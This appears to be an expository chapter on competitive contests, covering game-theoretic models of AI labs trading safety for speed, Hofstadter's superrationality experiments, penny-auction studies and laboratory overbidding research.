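Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain here. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range pacing may last only if the delay is short. Information about rivals lowers the danger when it lets firms make their restraint conditional on what rivals do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it raises the danger, because teams can use it only to decide how much risk to take, not to respond to a rival's move. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also studied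 information in a 2024 paper, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as examining how uncertainty over differing capabilities affects investment in safety.

Restraint depends on trust as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent and only developing new systems, not using existing ones, creates danger. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each would see the other stop immediately, neither goes past a certain level of technology, because each knows that if it stopped, the other would too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

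Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and faster detection can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

Both models assume that firms know how the risk grows with capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can slow down to wait for it but can't spend money to speed it up.

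### More rivals and a limited budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

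A version of the worked example with five developers shows how that can happen. Each starts with a 20% chance of winning, a developer that cuts safety takes 5 percentage points from each of the other four, and *L* is 100. If all five cut, each expects 20 from the prize and a loss of 25 from disaster, for a total of −5. Each stays in because a developer that withdrew would give up its 20 and still face a 20% risk of disaster from the other four, for a total of −20.

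Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power therefore may not reduce the risk. The result assumes that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Safety work that also improved the product would weaken the trade-off.

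According to the summary, one firm can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. That can't happen in the worked example, where a firm gains the same from cutting safety whatever its rival does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals respond by slowing down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The threshold ratio is *N(N − 2)* for *N* labs, at least for small changes. It is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five, so caution is less likely to spread when there are more labs.

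### How much depends on the prize, the rivals and the shared harm

Gan also assigns numbers to a model of a race through what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses top human scientists. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for research into stronger models. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's potential gains.

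A lab in this model accepts another month of delay if the delay removes at least

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

of cumulative risk, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early helps a lab win, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs can gain altogether. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from a rival. For three labs the total is 8.3% a month. A rule that bound all three would require only *r*, or 0.25%, since nobody could then gain on anyone else.

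| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival helps half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival doesn't help | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the model and don't estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that labs would race at that pace. The model therefore can't test whether the prize drives real labs. Its comparisons between cases are more useful and show how sensitive the results are to the prize.

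Even so, the share of the added risk from racing that is due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first, because the prize and the harm that labs don't count multiply each other's effects. If arriving early stops helping, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If each lab first has to count all the harm from its own research, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap.

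The number of rivals has a less certain effect. In the table, Gan assumes that total risk at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own risk, labs may race less hard as their number grows, although total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates. *Racing to the Precipice* also includes an exception in which more teams can mean less risk, so no general rule follows from the number of rivals alone.

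Shared harm makes restraint better for everyone only if restraint reduces that harm. When Gan assumes that labs learn nothing about safety over time, delay only adds months of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow research. Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the pressure to race. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and the labs respond by racing faster.

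### When cooperation is stable

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, list five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. Companies cooperate, in their sense, when they keep safety work at an acceptable level, and they can still compete on everything else. Four of the factors correspond to the four payoffs in a two-player game.

- Shared Upside: both gain a lot if both are careful.
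- Low Exposure: a company loses little by being careful alone.
- Low Advantage: a company gains little by cutting safety alone.
- Shared Downside: both lose a lot if both cut.

The fifth, High Trust, is the confidence each has in the other.

In the worked example with *L* at 300, the payoffs are 50 for joint care, 55 for cutting alone, 15 for being careful alone and 20 for joint cutting. A penalty of 10 for cutting alone lowers its payoff to 45, which makes the game a stag hunt. A developer then needs to be 50% sure that its rival will be careful before it chooses to be careful itself. Raising the payoff for joint care by 20 points, to 70, would reduce that threshold to 17%, as would lowering the payoff for cutting alone by 20, to 25. A change of only 4 points has the same effect if it raises the payoff for being careful alone to 19 or lowers the payoff for joint cutting to 16. Near these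 numbers, protecting a careful developer from loss reduces the threshold far more per point than promising it a larger reward.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies bear more of the cost of failures. Liability could do the same for AI by raising *L*, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and the catastrophe might leave no court to enforce the judgment.

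### Is it a race?

In some of these models, whoever finishes first gets the whole prize. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI works this way. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. There may be no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to give up safety for speed.

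How much this changes depends on the size of the advantage. If cutting safety raises the chance of winning by 5 points instead of 20, the developers in the worked example cut safety only when *L* is below 100. But developers can face a dilemma even without a winner-take-all prize. Askell and colleagues expect companies in a continuing race to keep sacrificing safety for speed if being ahead is at least moderately valuable, especially when the gaps between them are small. In Gan's baseline, the labs still race at full speed even though a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins only 55% of the time.

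Others accept that there is a race but dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual view as a prisoner's dilemma but argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates believe and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model in which the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the worked example, no value of *L* would deter either developer if a disaster were just as likely whichever one won. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one developer can reduce the danger by holding back.

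A common argument against restraint is that it lets somebody worse take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build an AI far more capable than people. This can be a serious problem even for a developer that cares only about avoiding disaster. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A fairly careful developer's system has a 4% chance of causing one if the developer races and no chance if it holds back, while its rival's has a 20% chance either way. If both race, each wins half the time and the overall risk is 12%. If the careful developer holds back, the rival wins 70% of the time and the risk rises to 14%. With the other numbers unchanged, restraint lowers the risk only if the rival's system is less than 10% likely to cause a disaster.

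The replies to this calculation challenge its assumption that the rival's behavior is fixed. *Against racing to AGI* recommends international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, to change what rivals do. If the rival in this example also held back and its risk fell to zero, neither developer would lose ground and the danger would disappear. But in Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to hold back wouldn't last, because once every lab has slowed to the common pace, each one gains by speeding up again.

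## Public contests and pay-to-bid auctions

The models above assume that players calculate their best choice, but real people may not. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested this in his *Scientific American* column, with the magazine's money as the prize. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the columns with his later thoughts.

### Twenty friends and one decision

Hofstadter's first trial was the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each of twenty friends made a single choice against all the others. He asked them to consult nobody, phone in their choice the same day and explain it briefly. He told them to try to make as much money as possible for themselves, rather than to beat the others.

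Fourteen players escalated and six held back. Each escalator received $43, with $5 from each of the six who held back and $1 from each of the other thirteen escalators. Those who held back received $15 each. If all twenty had held back, each would have received $57. But an escalator who alone switched to holding back would have dropped to $18, and any one of the six could have raised their payoff to $39 by escalating.

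Most of the people Hofstadter quotes who escalated reasoned much as game theory predicts. David Policansky compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep trying to justify restraint and gave up because his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once.

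The friends who held back gave more varied reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Brenner's answer shows that the players weren't competing only for dollars, since they knew Hofstadter might publish their choices. Twenty friends of one columnist are also an unusual group, and no comparable group played in private or for larger sums. The trial shows that clever people can escalate together with real money at stake, but not how often people in general would.

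### Should people who think alike hold back?

Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to hold back. His argument for superrationality assumes that the players are all rational, know this about each other, and face the same payoffs. If they can settle the question by reasoning alone, he says, they must all reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The players will therefore all hold back or all escalate. A player who realizes this only has to compare the $57 each gets if all hold back with the $19 each gets if all escalate, and should hold back.

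The argument doesn't require one player to influence another. A child who finds a mistake and changes 49 to 39 doesn't affect what the other child wrote, but now expects the other child's answer to be 39. Hofstadter thinks the same reasoning applies even if the other players' choices are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

Superrational players don't always choose complete restraint. Consider a game in which two players each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both escalate, while a player who escalates alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each independently holds back with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* is 1. If the payoff for escalating alone were 7 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 5*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is 5/6.

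The usual objection is that players can't change what others choose, so they should take those choices as given, and escalating then always pays more. Hofstadter agrees that players should escalate if their decisions are independent, but he denies that the decisions of rational people in the same position are independent.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how similarly people think. Suppose some of the other nineteen players reason exactly as a given player does and will make the same choice, while 30% of the rest hold back regardless. If eight players reason the same way as the given player, that player expects about $34 from holding back and $32 from escalating. With seven, the figures are about $32 and $33, so the player should escalate. Holding back is therefore the better choice only when a player's own choice is fairly strong evidence of what many others will do.

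Hofstadter's friends gave little sign of being that similar. He says that nearly all of them missed the crucial step in the argument, and that those who held back did so for the wrong reasons. Scott Buresh came close to the right argument. He noticed that he wanted to hold back about a third of the time, assumed he was typical and predicted that six or seven people would hold back. His prediction was right, but he concluded from it that escalating would earn him more. He had used his own inclinations to predict what the others would do, but hadn't considered that his final decision was also evidence of theirs.

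Hofstadter partly blames his letter. It described the friends as very bright, but he later wished it had also told them that everyone was to decide by reason alone. A clearer letter might have led to more restraint, but only among people who accept his view of what reason requires, and he reports no second trial. A superrational player who knows that the others don't accept that view faces an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and should escalate.

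In Wolf's dilemma, twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, but his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, would push even if the others were all logicians.

The game is a stag hunt, and Hofstadter describes how "reverberant doubt" could lead players to push. A player who wavers slightly realizes that the other nineteen are probably wavering too, which is a much stronger reason to push. At these payoffs, however, a slight doubt is not enough to make pushing worthwhile. Refraining is the better bet as long as the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they decide independently, refraining is still better when each of them has an 11% chance of pushing.

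### One telegram for a billion dollars

Identical choices work well in both of these games, but they fail in one that Hofstadter calls the Platonia dilemma. An imaginary trillionaire offers twenty people the chance to win a billion dollars. Any of them can claim it by sending a free telegram within 48 hours, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one telegram arrives. The twenty may not contact one another or share the money.

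They get nothing if they all reply and nothing if they all stay silent. They can still all follow the same procedure, however, by rolling a die and replying only if a particular face comes up. If each of *N* players replies with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one reply is

*Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹*,

which is highest when *p* = 1/*N*. With twenty players and a twenty-sided die, the chance is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Nobody replies 36% of the time, and two or more people reply 26% of the time. As the number of players grows, the chance of a winner falls toward 1/*e*, or about 37%. If the players tossed coins instead, as Morgan did in the earlier game, they would produce a winner only about once in 52,000 attempts.

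The plan gives each player a 1.9% chance of winning. Someone who ignored an unlucky roll and replied anyway would have a 38% chance, provided the other nineteen followed their rolls. Hofstadter answers that a person who ignores the die never really decided to follow it. That may be true, but the temptation remains. He also imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately sends or withholds the player's name, leaving no chance to reconsider.

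If the rules allowed communication, the twenty players could draw lots to decide who sends a telegram, and one of them would always win. The other nineteen would gain nothing by breaking the agreement, because a second telegram would cancel the prize. The dilemma is hard mainly because identical people have no way to choose which of them should send the telegram.

### The Luring Lottery

In June 1983, Hofstadter opened his next contest to readers, offering a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries by writing that number on a single postcard, and each entry had an equal chance of winning.

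Let *M* be the million dollars, *x* a reader's own entries and *Y* everybody else's. The reader wins with probability *x/(x + Y)* and then receives *M/(x + Y)*, so the expected winnings are

*Mx/(x + Y)²*.

This is highest when *x* equals *Y*, so the reader's best reply is to match the combined entries of everyone else. If the others have made 1,000 entries, a reader who submits one wins about $1 on average, while a reader who submits 1,000 wins $250 on average. Submitting 1,000 entries instead of one also cuts the prize from $999 to $500.

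With two players, any pair of equal numbers is a Nash equilibrium, and both players prefer that number to be 1. With three or more, no set of fixed numbers is an equilibrium, because every player would need half of all the entries. If players started with one entry each and all adjusted at the same time, three players would double their entries every round, and ten would multiply theirs by nine. In an ordinary lottery contest, escalation stops at a certain level because competing harder takes more effort, but here writing a larger number takes no extra effort.

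Superrational readers would roll dice again. If *N* readers each send one entry with the same probability, a probability of about 1.5/*N* maximizes the average prize. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 people had read his column carefully, so each should have rolled a die with 6,667 sides. On average 1.5 entries would arrive, with a 22% chance of none. The prize, counted as zero if nobody entered, would average about $517,000, or $52 per reader. The average would drop to $380,000 with a 3,000-sided die, because too many people would enter, and to $346,000 with a 20,000-sided die, because usually nobody would enter.

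By this standard, sending even one entry without first rolling a die isn't restraint. If all 10,000 readers had sent one entry, the prize would have been $100 and each could have expected to win one cent. Many of those who asked for one entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but Hofstadter thought they were wrong to. Yet a reader who was sure that everyone else was rolling dice could have raised their expected winnings from $52 to about $345,000 by sending a card without rolling.

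More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Hofstadter published part of the tally.

| Number written | Postcards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,133 |
| 2 to 9 | 82 |
| 10 | 49 |
| 100 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 46 |
| One million | 33 |
| One billion | 11 |
| Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10²³) | 1 |
| A googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 9 |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros) | 14 |

If only the people who asked for one entry had taken part, the prize would have been $883. It would have fallen to $519 after adding those who asked for 2 to 10 entries, to $125 after adding those who asked for 100, and to about $19 after adding those who asked for 1,000. Adding the 33 people who asked for a million entries each would have reduced it to 3 cents.

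Dozens of other readers filled their cards with nines or strings of factorial signs, and a few used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter doubted anyone could say which was the largest. He never learned who won, and the prize was effectively zero. He had expected this, which is partly why he felt sure the magazine's money was safe.

One person was enough to destroy the prize, so the result doesn't show that most readers escalated. Fewer than 1% of those who replied wrote a googolplex. If each of 10,000 readers had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing such a number, the chance that nobody would do so was about 1 in 22,000. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled a die and lost, but most who held back sent nothing, so nobody can tell how many others rolled and lost and how many weren't interested.

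It is also unclear how many entrants wanted the money. Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who wrote a number above a million expected to be the only one, and some told him they were sure of winning. But a googolplex of entries would have made the prize worthless even for a sole entrant, so these readers may have been joking or competing to name the largest number. Hofstadter had no second lottery with a fixed prize for comparison, which might have helped to separate these motives.

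### Paying for every bid

Bidders in online penny auctions spent their own money. Swoopo, a company founded in Germany in 2005, charged American customers 75 cents for each bid. A bid made the customer the leader, raised the item's price by a small fixed amount and added time to a countdown. If the countdown ended before anyone else bid, the leader bought the item at the current price. The other bidders got nothing back for their bids. Many sites raised the price by a penny per bid, which gave the auctions their name.

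As in the war of attrition, customers in equilibrium bid just often enough for each bid to break even on average. If an item is worth $75 and bids don't raise its price, a 75-cent bid has a 1% chance of being the last, and the average auction brings in what the item is worth. If bids raise the price, each new bid must have a better chance of winning than the one before. At a price of $25, for example, winning is worth only $50, so the chance must be 1.5%. The customers would do best jointly if one of them bid once and everyone else stayed out, since the item would then cost them only 75 cents plus any price increase.

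In practice, customers paid well above the break-even level. Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, examined 166,000 Swoopo auctions and found average profit margins of more than 50%. Over about four years, the company took in roughly $26 million more than the items were worth. Augenblick estimated most of the values from Amazon prices, which may be inaccurate, but in the about 2,200 auctions for cash, bidders paid an average of 204% of the face value. Swoopo nevertheless lost money on slightly more than half of its auctions and made its profit on those that lasted much longer than expected.

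Bidding became a worse deal as an auction went on. Late in a long auction, a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average. Customers became less likely to quit as they spent more. Their chance of quitting at each step was more than 10% after a few bids and less than 1% after hundreds. *Learning through simultaneous play* (Gonçalves and Fonseca, 2016), another study of penny auctions, found the same tendency.

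People who want an item more may both spend more and stay longer, so Augenblick compared each customer's behavior across auctions. When a customer's spending in an auction doubled, the chance of leaving after the next bid fell by about 2 percentage points. He concludes that customers kept going partly because of money they had already lost. Because nobody assigned the spending at random, his comparison can't rule out that the same person wanted an item more on some days than on others. Past spending also can't explain why, from the beginning, auctions with a one-cent price increase were less likely to end than predicted.

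### Who loses and who leaves

The rival site BigDeal published the full bidding history of its auctions, so researchers could follow customers until they quit. In *Selling a Dollar for More Than a Dollar*, Wang and Xu (2013; journal version 2016) tracked 207,069 customers who placed 22.6 million bids. In one auction for an iPad, the winner spent $117.47 in total, while the site collected $4,937.72 from all the bidders.

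Most customers didn't stay long. Half entered no more than three auctions, and half were active on only one day. The next table groups customers by how many auctions they entered.

| Auctions entered | Share of customers | Share who lost money | Combined gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 89% | 94% | −$3.56 million |
| 16 to 49 | 9% | 87% | −$1.24 million |
| 50 or more | 2% | 68% | +$0.81 million |

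BigDeal made about $4 million overall, or 15% of the value of what it sold. Its margin was lower partly because customers who lost an auction could usually put the cost of their bids toward buying the same item at its posted price. Wang and Xu found lower margins on iPads and packs of bids when this option was available.

The most active 2% of customers won 64% of the auctions that were open to everyone. Most of them still lost money, but 30 made more than $10,000 each. The successful ones tended to bid immediately after a rival or in the last few seconds of the 30-second countdown. Someone who bids in the middle of the countdown gives up the chance to see whether another person will bid first. The 986 active customers who placed fewer than 5% of their bids in the middle together gained $1.15 million, while the 374 who placed more than 20% there lost $120,000.

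The two studies disagree about learning. Augenblick finds that complete beginners lose an average of 60 cents on each 75-cent bid, and that only the most experienced customers, with tens of thousands of bids, make a small profit. Wang and Xu, responding to an earlier draft, say that such averages make learning look slower than it is. On BigDeal, skilled customers made money from their first few auctions, and most of the others quickly learned to quit. A small group kept bidding and losing, perhaps because they enjoyed the gamble.

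Wang and Xu also disagree with Augenblick about whether the business could last. They report that penny auction sites had 25% as many visitors as eBay in November 2010 but only 12% in October 2011, and both Swoopo and BigDeal closed in 2011. Augenblick's page-view data, which run into 2012, show a generally growing market. A newer site, QuiBids, was making an estimated $550,000 a week.

In both accounts, the sites relied on a steady supply of inexperienced customers. In almost every week, most of BigDeal's profit came from customers who had joined within the previous seven days. Because these customers chose to sign up, perhaps after seeing advertisements for cheap electronics, their losses don't show how the general public would bid. The losses do show that a contest can stay wasteful even when most people learn to avoid it, as long as newcomers replace those who leave.

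## Laboratory contests and overbidding

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the uncertainties of penny auctions because experimenters set a cash prize, explain the rules to everyone and record every choice.

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2012), in *Overdissipation and Convergence in Rent-seeking Experiments*, ran typical lottery contests with students at the University of East Anglia. In each session, twelve students played 30 rounds. Every round, the software sorted them into new groups of four to compete for 80 francs, an invented currency worth 2.5 pence a franc. A student could choose any effort from 0 to 80, and each unit cost one franc and worked like a lottery ticket. After each round, students saw their own effort, the group's total, whether they had won and what they had earned. At the end, the experimenters paid them their earnings from five randomly drawn rounds, plus £15 to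 cover any losses.

In equilibrium each student would spend 15 francs, but the average was 26.2. A typical group therefore spent 105 francs on a prize of 80, and its members lost an average of 6 francs each. If they had all spent nothing, they would have gained 20 each. The median choice was 20 francs, a quarter of the prize and the most that could be a best reply to any spending by the others. The most common choice was close to zero, so the high average came from a mixture of people who barely competed and people who spent heavily. Spending fell by about a quarter of a franc per round over the session.

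Other experimenters vary these details. Many give participants an endowment each round, which they can spend or keep. Some keep the same groups throughout, and some tell participants only their own results.

### How much people overspend

Overbidding means spending more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Millner and Pratt found it in 1989, in the first laboratory test of a lottery contest. Pairs of participants competed for $8, and the average participant spent $2.24, 12% more than the predicted $2. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) point out in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* that participants in that experiment bought their chances gradually and could watch what others were buying.

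Later experiments, in which people usually chose once per round without seeing their rivals' choices, mostly found more overbidding. Sheremeta reviewed 30 of them in 2013 and found a median rate of 72%. Four players competing for a prize of 100 should spend 75 between them. If they overbid by 72%, they would spend 129 and each lose about 7 on average. Two players who overbid at the same rate would spend 86 between them and still make a small profit.

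The rate varies widely around that median. In the earlier experiments that Fallucchi and colleagues list, spending ranges from 68% to 329% of the predicted level. Part of the variation comes from group size. Lim and colleagues gave people an endowment of 1,200 and had them compete for a prize of 1,000 in groups of two, four or nine.

| Players | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Actual total |
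|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 2,934 |

People spent about the same whatever the size of their group, so nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize. People in larger groups should have spent much less, because each had a smaller chance of winning.

Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the 30 experiments from the 2013 review. They estimate that each extra player adds about 21 percentage points to the overbidding rate. Overbidding also rises with the endowment up to about 1.4 times the prize, then falls, perhaps because people with a lot of money care less about winning more. The rate was 45 points higher in contests played only once than in repeated contests against changing opponents, which suggests that experience reduces overbidding.

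That last result is less secure than the others. Two earlier analyses of the same data found no clear effect of repetition, and the effect became clear only after Chowdhury and Marini added a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. The experiments took place in only five Western countries, and Chowdhury and Marini lacked the data to give more precise experiments more weight. The 72% figure is therefore a rough midpoint for laboratory participants in a few countries, and a contest with different rules may produce a very different rate.

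### Where theory predicts better

Overbidding is much less consistent outside the lottery contest. In a rank-order tournament, luck adds to or subtracts from each contestant's effort, and whoever has the highest result wins. Average effort in experiments with these tournaments is often close to what theory predicts. According to the 2024 survey by Chowdhury and colleagues, people don't necessarily overbid in all-pay auctions with two bidders, but they do with more than two. Bids in all-pay auctions tend to cluster at the top and bottom of the range, although theory predicts that every amount is equally likely in the simplest two-bidder case.

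Overbidding in an all-pay auction can leave bidders with a net loss. In *Contests with money and time*, Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018) had people compete by paying money in some auctions and giving up time in others. Participants made a net loss on average in both.

Most of theory's predictions about what makes a contest more or less wasteful hold up, although it predicts the amount of waste less accurately. Sheremeta's 2018 review finds that people spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more. Total spending rises with the number of contestants and falls when one contestant has a clear advantage.

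Experience helps less in contests with several stages. When people repeat an ordinary contest, their effort usually moves toward the predicted level. In some experiments on a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting far enough ahead in a series of battles, the gap between actual and predicted effort did not shrink. A player who moves second and can see the first player's effort often tries to equalize the chances of winning, even when spending less would earn more.

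Groups overbid even more than individuals when each member decides separately how much to contribute. But in one experiment, pairs who exchanged messages before bidding together spent less than individuals did. How a group makes its decision may therefore affect its bidding as much as being a group does.

### Pleasure in winning

People may overbid because they enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this by having participants play 30 rounds in groups of four for a prize of 120, and then bid once for a prize of zero, knowing they would have to pay their bids. More than 40% bid something for the zero prize, and those who bid more for it had also tended to bid more in the earlier rounds.

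A taste for winning would have to be very strong to explain overbidding by itself. If winning gives a player pleasure worth *w*, the player acts as though a prize of *V* were worth *V + w*, and equilibrium spending rises in proportion. With a prize of 100, overbidding of 72% would therefore require pleasure worth 72.

*Strategic Thinking in Contests* (Bruner, Cox and colleagues, 2019) provides data for a rough estimate of how much overbidding comes from pleasure in winning. Its 188 participants bid an average of 4.01 tokens in a two-player contest for 8 tokens, about twice the predicted 2. For a prize of zero, they bid an average of 0.59. If everyone enjoyed winning equally, bids of 0.59 would mean that winning itself was worth about 2.4 tokens. Adding 2.4 to the prize raises the predicted bid from 2 to 2.6, which accounts for less than a third of the overbidding. Some people may also have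 bid for nothing out of boredom or confusion, in which case pleasure explains even less. But some people may enjoy winning only when there is a prize, and this estimate would miss that.

To learn more about motives, Bruner and colleagues put participants into teams of two, in which each member sent the other a suggested bid and a message explaining it. People whose messages stressed winning and ignored the cost had bid about 1.9 tokens more than others when playing alone, after allowing for the other measures in the study. But only 22 to 29 of the 188 messages were like this, depending on who coded them, so these people raised the average bid by only about a quarter of a token. The most common messages weighed costs against benefits. Most participants evidently understood that higher bids cost more, but on average they still bid too much.

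### Wanting to beat the others

Some people may care about earning more than their rivals. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and each minds a rival's gain as much as a loss of their own, each spends 50 instead of 25, so together they spend the entire value of the prize. Mago and colleagues estimated from participants' choices that 67% behaved as though they wanted to do better than the others.

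An experiment by Cox in 2017 counts against this explanation. He had some people compete against a robot, which has no earnings to envy, and on average they bid about as much as people who faced a human rival. In a 2018 experiment by Sheremeta, more competitive people did bid more, but the link disappeared once he controlled for other traits. Estimates like those of Mago and colleagues may partly reflect bidders' mistakes, because bidding too much by mistake can look like trying to win at any cost.

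### Mistakes

Confusion leads to overbidding because there is more room for error above the equilibrium than below it. With four players and a prize of 120, the equilibrium bid is 22.5. A confused player who picks a number at random from 0 to 120 bids 60 on average.

Sheremeta tested whether mistakes help explain overbidding by capping bids at 60 in some groups and 40 in others. Both caps are well above the equilibrium bid of 22.5, so they should not affect players who make no mistakes. Random bidding would average 30 under the higher cap and 20 under the lower one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0.

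These results closely fit the mistake explanation. Pleasure in winning alone can't easily explain them, since people who enjoy winning should bid more than 22.5 under either limit. But a limit of 40 also lowers the bids of anyone who would deliberately have bid 50, and only 12 people played under it. The 2004 experiment with the lowest spending in Fallucchi and colleagues' list also fits the mistake explanation. Its participants had an endowment of 40, so random bids would have averaged 20, below the equilibrium bid of 27. They bid about 18 or 19.

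Overbidding doesn't seem to come from misjudging rivals. Bruner and colleagues asked participants to guess the other player's bid, and the average guess was 3.87 tokens, close to the actual average of 4.01. The bid that pays best against 3.87 is about 1.7 tokens, less than half of what participants bid on average.

### Impulsiveness and overconfidence

Impulsive people may bid before they have thought about the cost. Researchers measure impulsiveness with the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Cox and Sheremeta both found that people who gave more wrong answers bid more. In 2018, Sheremeta compared several explanations for overbidding and found that impulsiveness was the main one. Bruner and colleagues found that each extra correct answer, out of six, was associated with a bid 0.27 tokens lower in the individual contest. They found no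 clear link between test scores and the bids people suggested to a teammate.

Researchers cannot randomly assign impulsiveness, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from changing the bid limit. A low score may also reflect poor arithmetic, which would lead to mistakes however long a person thought. Participants spent almost four minutes on average writing to their teammates to suggest a bid, yet those suggestions averaged 3.97 tokens, almost the same as the bids they had just made alone. The extra time alone did not make them more cautious, although some may have repeated their earlier choice.

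Overconfidence is harder to isolate. A lottery contest leaves little room for it, since a unit of effort is equally effective whoever spends it. The theory discussed earlier also implies that overconfidence would reduce spending when there are two players. People can also misjudge probabilities without being overconfident. In Breaban and colleagues' experiments, people who judged probabilities more accurately made better decisions in auctions for money, but not in auctions for time.

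Mistakes have the best experimental support as a cause of overbidding, and pleasure in winning probably contributes. Fear of risk can't be the main cause, because people who dislike risk or loss tend to bid less. Much of the variation remains unexplained. In Bruner and colleagues' data, preferences, guesses about rivals, test scores and messages together explain only about 23% of the differences between individual bids.

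### What people learn from their rivals

If mistakes are important, people should do better when they can see more of what happened. Fallucchi and colleagues found that whether seeing more helps depends on how the contest awards its prize. They put students in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. In each round, everyone received 1,000 points and competed for another 1,000. In half of the groups, one winner took the whole prize, and each person's chance of winning equaled their share of the group's spending. In the other half, the prize was divided in proportion to spending. In both kinds of contest, each person spends about 222 points in equilibrium. The next table gives spending in the last 30 rounds as a percentage of that level.

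| | People see only their own results | People also see rivals' spending and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a share | 98% | 119% |
| One winner | 166% | 113% |

When everyone got a share of the prize, people could see clearly how spending affected their earnings, and they learned to spend about the right amount if they had no information about rivals. Information about rivals gave them somebody to copy. Suppose a group spends 700 points, so that each point spent brings back 1.43. A member who spends 300 gains 129, and one who spends 200 gains 86. The biggest spender appears to have the best strategy, but if the others copy it, total spending rises and each point brings back less. Copying keeps looking worthwhile until the group's total spending equals the prize.

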